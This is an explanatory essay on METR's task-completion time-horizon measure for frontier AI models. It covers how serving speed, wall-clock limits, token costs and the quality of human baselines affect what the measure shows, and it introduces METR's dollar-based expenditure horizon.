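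METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls the time horizon a "measure of the difficulty of a task, rather than the time an AI spends" on it. It rejects the common reading of the horizon as the length of time a model can work by itself.

### From human times to a curve

METR first pays skilled people to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the task counts as a two-hour task. METR's public data, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cover 228 tasks, typically with about four human attempts each. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and used a time supplied by an expert.

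METR then runs the model six times on each task and records whether each run succeeded. From these results it estimates how the chance of success, p, falls as the human time, t, increases:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number α is larger for a more capable model, and β says how quickly the odds fall each time the human time doubles. The fitted curve crosses 50% where the right side equals zero, so

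50% time horizon = 2^(α ÷ β)

Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and a β of 0.7. The formula predicts that it completes 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore about one hour.

The formula includes how long humans take but, as Nguyen and Fithian note, not how long the AI takes. A run that passes after ten minutes therefore counts the same as one that passes after five hours.

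Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists these horizons from METR's chart:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The time horizon of Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to find where success falls to 50%, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In May 2026, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

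METR has since published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Which limits METR's agents run under

METR's agents work until they reach "a token and time limit", but METR's description of the method doesn't give either limit. After the runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, but it doesn't describe a similar check for time.

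The time limit seems to matter only rarely. METR says the roughly 1,000 runs for one model should in theory take about a day, so a single run can't normally last much longer than that. METR also says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent four times as fast as a person would finish a 16-hour task in four hours.

The RE-Bench tasks are the most likely exception, because METR doesn't say whether its time-horizon runs keep the original study's time budgets. If they do, an agent on a slow server could complete fewer experiments. The effect is limited because RE-Bench has only seven tasks, but they are among the longer ones, so they help determine where the curve falls for a strong model.

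METR leaves agents' exact run times out of its results because they vary greatly with the inference provider and the agent's set-up. For models with public weights, METR has to choose a provider itself. It looks for one that offers stable, correct inference and, because METR's tasks are private, doesn't keep the data. That provider may be fast or slow.

The same model's time horizon can change when the test changes. When METR introduced a larger task suite and new evaluation software in January 2026, its estimates rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 (METR, 2026). These figures don't isolate the effect of serving speed or any other single cause, but they are a reason to compare horizons only when the set-up is the same.

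### The same horizon at ten times the speed

If no time limit stops the agent, faster serving shortens the run but does not change the agent's time horizon. Suppose a task would take a person 400 minutes and an agent writes 400,000 tokens to complete it. The table shows how long the run takes, with and without an hour of tool time.

| Generation speed (tokens per second) | Writing only | With one hour of tool time |
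|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 500 | 13 minutes | 1 hour 13 minutes |

The agent writes the same text and runs the same commands at both speeds, so it has the same chance of passing. METR would record the task as 400 minutes long either way. But for the user, the faster run finishes 10 times as quickly if the agent only writes, and 2.6 times as quickly if it also needs an hour to run tools.

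If an agent uses 1,000 tokens for each minute of human work, as in this example, then at 50 tokens per second it does that work in 20 seconds. This is three times as fast as the person, which fits METR's "several times faster". At 17 tokens per second, the agent would take about as long as the person, but its time horizon would be the same.

### When a clock cuts the horizon short

Suppose the evaluator stops every run after one hour. For simplicity, assume that tools take no time and that every task needs exactly 1,000 output tokens for each minute it takes a human. At 50 tokens per second, the agent can write 180,000 tokens in an hour, enough for a task that takes a human 180 minutes. It fails every longer task, however capable it is.

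For the same model, with a horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.7, the third column of the table shows the task length at which the success rate drops to 50% or jumps below it.

| Generation speed (tokens per second) | Longest task that fits in an hour | Where success reaches 50% | Horizon from a fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90 minutes | 90 minutes | about 65 minutes |
| 50 | 180 minutes | 180 minutes | about 100 minutes |
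| 200 | 720 minutes | 240 minutes | about 185 minutes |
| No time limit | Any | 240 minutes | 240 minutes |

Going by the third column, the time limit shortens the horizon only at 25 and 50 tokens per second. At 200 tokens per second, the agent has time for tasks three times as long as its horizon, so the limit seems to have no effect.

METR's method would show a larger effect, because it fits a smooth curve to all the results at once. The last column is a calculation for ten invented tasks, each twice as long as the one before, from just under 4 minutes to 32 hours. With the time limit, the model always fails the longest tasks, which it would otherwise sometimes complete. A logistic curve can't drop suddenly to zero, so the fitted curve shifts towards shorter tasks. The exact values depend on which tasks the suite contains, but the direction of the effect doesn't. A time limit can lower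 the measured horizon even if it stops only runs on tasks well beyond that horizon.

METR acknowledges the same weakness in the curve in a discussion of the measure's limits. It explains that better results on the hardest tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon because the curve has only two adjustable numbers.

A wall-clock limit would distort comparisons between strong models the most. With a one-hour limit and 50 tokens per second, models with true horizons of 12 and 24 hours would both have a measured 50% horizon of 180 minutes, by the third column's measure. At 200 tokens per second, both would have a measured horizon of 720 minutes. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the models had become four times as capable.

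A wall-clock limit is also more likely to affect the result on longer tasks. If an agent writes 1,000 output tokens for each minute a human would need, a project that takes a human 160 hours requires 9.6 million tokens. Writing them takes 53 hours at 50 tokens per second and 5.3 hours at 500. A one-day limit leaves ample time for a 16-hour task but would stop the slower agent less than halfway through the 160-hour project.

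### Why a human minute has no fixed price in tokens

The rate of 1,000 tokens per human minute is an unrealistic simplification. McFadyen and colleagues found a rough proportion between tokens and human time, but only for the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, and similar tasks differed widely. In the one-hour example at 50 tokens per second, a model has time for a task that takes a person up to six hours if the task needs 500 tokens per human minute, but only up to 90 minutes if it needs 2,000.

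People and agents also spend their time differently. METR attributes much of the agents' speed to taking fewer actions. An agent can often write a program in one go and has to look up less, whereas a person revises it step by step. An agent might therefore need almost no time to read documentation that takes a person an hour, but dozens of steps to track down an obscure bug that takes a person just as long.

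Some models can complete long tasks without writing out any reasoning. *Think Fast* (2026) measured time horizons for models that had to answer without a chain of thought, and its median forecast was that these horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* later reported that GPT-6 Astra's horizon on the same task suite was already around 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra came so close to the top of the suite.

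At 1,000 tokens per human minute, a problem that takes a human 30 minutes would require 30,000 tokens, which take ten minutes to generate at 50 tokens per second. A model that answers directly generates only the answer, which might take a few seconds. For such problems, the time to first token could matter more than the generation speed.

*Think Fast* also gives each model a "reasoning token horizon", which measures the length of tasks in reasoning tokens instead of human time. This measure is easier to convert to wall-clock time than one in human hours, because dividing the number of tokens by the generation speed gives the time needed to write them. But models write different amounts for the same task, so the result would still be specific to one model and one server.

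Even a task's difficulty for AI doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the models' successes and failures, and found that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They didn't measure tokens, but if tasks that take humans 5 and 25 minutes are about equally hard for a model, it would be surprising if the model consistently needed five times as many tokens for the longer one.

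METR found that time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software and research tasks, partly because the models perceive images poorly. On screen-based tasks, an agent can even be slower than a person. A person can close a pop-up window in a second, but an agent that takes 22 seconds per step, as in the earlier examples, is much slower even if it clicks correctly the first time.

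### Two eight-hour tasks

Tool time is another reason human hours differ from machine hours, because the human time for a task can include hours of waiting for a training run to finish.

Consider two tasks that each take a person eight hours. One consists entirely of writing and debugging code that runs instantly, while the other includes six hours of model training. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens for each minute that the person doesn't spend waiting.

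| Task | Agent at 50 tokens per second | Agent at 500 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of coding | 2 hours 40 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Two hours of coding, six of training | 6 hours 40 minutes | 6 hours 4 minutes |

The coding task and the training task are both eight-hour tasks on METR's scale. On the coding task, the agent is three times as fast as the person on the slower server and 30 times as fast on the faster one. On the training task, the agent is only slightly faster than the person on either server.

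OpenAI's figures on its own research, in *Research acceleration* (2026), show how much real work resembles the training task. Agents succeeded most often at monitoring training runs, at 79%. Monitoring a ten-hour run takes ten hours however fast the agent is, though a faster agent might react sooner when something goes wrong. Agents succeeded on only 25% of the tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, where faster generation could save more time.

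### Spending the saved time on more work

When serving is faster, a user could also keep the waiting time constant and let the agent do more work, instead of the same work in less time. This can raise what the agent achieves, because it can use a larger token budget in the same time.

In AISI's results on cybersecurity tasks, a budget 20 times as large lengthened the best models' 80% horizon about sevenfold. If each doubling of the budget had the same proportional effect, it lengthened the horizon by about 57%. As a rough estimate, that is the most a user could gain from a server twice as fast, while a server ten times as fast could lengthen the horizon by a factor of about 4.5. Tool time would reduce both figures, and a model that stops early would gain nothing.

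The agent could also use the time for repeated attempts. How much they help depends on why it fails. METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help on the mixed third, provided the user can tell a good result from a bad one. On the third where GPT-5 always failed, a faster server would mostly produce failures sooner.

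So a user who reads "50%" as an even chance on every task will overestimate how much speed helps. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance, four attempts would succeed at least once 94% of the time. With METR's three groups of tasks, and a 50% chance per attempt only in the mixed group, four attempts would succeed at least once on about 65% of tasks.

A provider's faster option can also be a different model with a different time horizon. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, for example, is smaller and faster than GPT-5.3-Codex and probably has a shorter horizon.

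### What users get from faster serving

METR's published list of horizons, as of September 2026, has no separate entry for a model on a fast tier. The closest evidence is Cerebras' own finding that GPT-5.6 Sol did professional work faster on Cerebras chips at matched quality. This is what one would expect if speed changes how long a run takes but not the model's ability. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, singled out an ultrafast version of GPT-6.2 Sol when the company released the model in November. He said that people would enjoy it but gave no measurements of what they achieve with it.

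Faster serving shortens only the time a user spends waiting for the AI, so the time the user spends on other work also limits the benefit. METR says that to turn a time horizon into an estimate of how much faster research becomes, one would have to measure how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for the AI, checking its output and writing code themselves.

Suppose a researcher spends 20 minutes explaining a task, waits two hours while the agent writes, and spends 40 minutes checking the result. The whole process takes three hours. If a faster server lets the agent write ten times as fast, the whole process takes 72 minutes, which is 2.5 times as fast. If the researcher does other work while waiting, the faster server delivers the result sooner but saves none of the researcher's working time.

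That second situation is common at OpenAI. By mid-October 2026, more than two-thirds of its researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over 10% were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The article also reports that the number of "agent workdays", which OpenAI defines as eight hours of continuous work by an agent, rose from 0.5 to 5.7 per researcher per day.

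An agent workday measures machine time, so it can't be compared directly with a human workday or a time horizon. The 5.7 agent workdays equal about 46 hours of agent running time per researcher per day. If OpenAI doubled the speed of its servers and the agents spent little time running tools, the same work would take about half as many agent workdays, which would make it look as though the agents were doing less.

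OpenAI separately estimates how long its agents' tasks would have taken people. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks estimated at two to four human hours and 35% of those estimated at four to eight. The human hours describe how difficult the tasks were, as a time horizon does, and don't show how long the agents ran.

Speed is also of little use when the work isn't good enough and someone has to redo it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that six models were given tasks from the work of Epoch AI's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

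### Whose hours are they?

Saying that an agent is "eight times as fast as a person" requires a reliable human time as well as a machine time. METR's critics object that the human times are noisy and that the people who produced them didn't know the projects they were working on.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, estimated how much errors in the human times could change METR's time horizons. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's calculation also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

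Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the sample of people is so small and biased that we can learn hardly anything of substance from the benchmark. METR describes the people it sampled as skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, and concedes that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. It left out failed attempts because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, and it says that treating all tasks consistently mattered most.

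That reply works well for the trend in horizons over time. If every human time is too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, and the rate of growth stays the same. ErnestScribbler's results support METR here, because the estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested.

A constant error in the human time matters in full when converting human time into machine time. Suppose an agent completes an "eight-hour task" in one hour. If the eight-hour figure could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, the agent could be anywhere from 3.5 to 18 times as fast as a typical professional.

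The baseline workers' lack of context could matter even more. METR's tasks are self-contained, and it says a two-hour task is best understood as what a new hire or freelancer, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. METR accepts that its times therefore probably overestimate how long an expert would take. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the gap at up to a factor of ten. An expert ten times as fast as METR's baseline would finish the eight-hour task in 48 minutes, ahead of the agent that needed an hour.

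Naam also compares benchmark horizons with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, he estimates that agents can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The difference may arise partly because experts know their own projects and partly because real work is messier than a benchmark. Slow serving probably doesn't explain it, since both companies can presumably run their models as fast as they like.

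The best comparison for a claim about speed is between an agent and the person who would otherwise do the work, on the same task and with the same tools. METR's human times are a reasonable substitute if that person would be a newly hired contractor.

### A horizon in dollars

METR has proposed another measure that would change with serving conditions. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI is better value only below that budget. The costs include running the AI, computing power for experiments, and human labour.

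METR measured the expenditure horizons of six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Each model could spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from an already highly optimised program. The models' horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved an improvement of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

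Unlike a time horizon, an expenditure horizon depends on the price of faster inference. OpenAI charges double the standard rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in fast mode, so an agent whose only cost was tokens would need twice the budget there for the same improvement, and its expenditure horizon would fall.

But an agent that rents GPUs may also pay for them while it writes. Suppose the machine costs $20 an hour and sits idle while the agent writes 400,000 tokens, which cost $20 at the standard rate. The idle time costs $44 at 50 tokens per second and $18 at 125, which fast mode could reach by running 2.5 times as fast. Fast mode would then add $20 to the token bill and save $26 on the machine. With a cheaper machine, or an agent that keeps the GPUs busy while it writes, the standard service would cost less overall.
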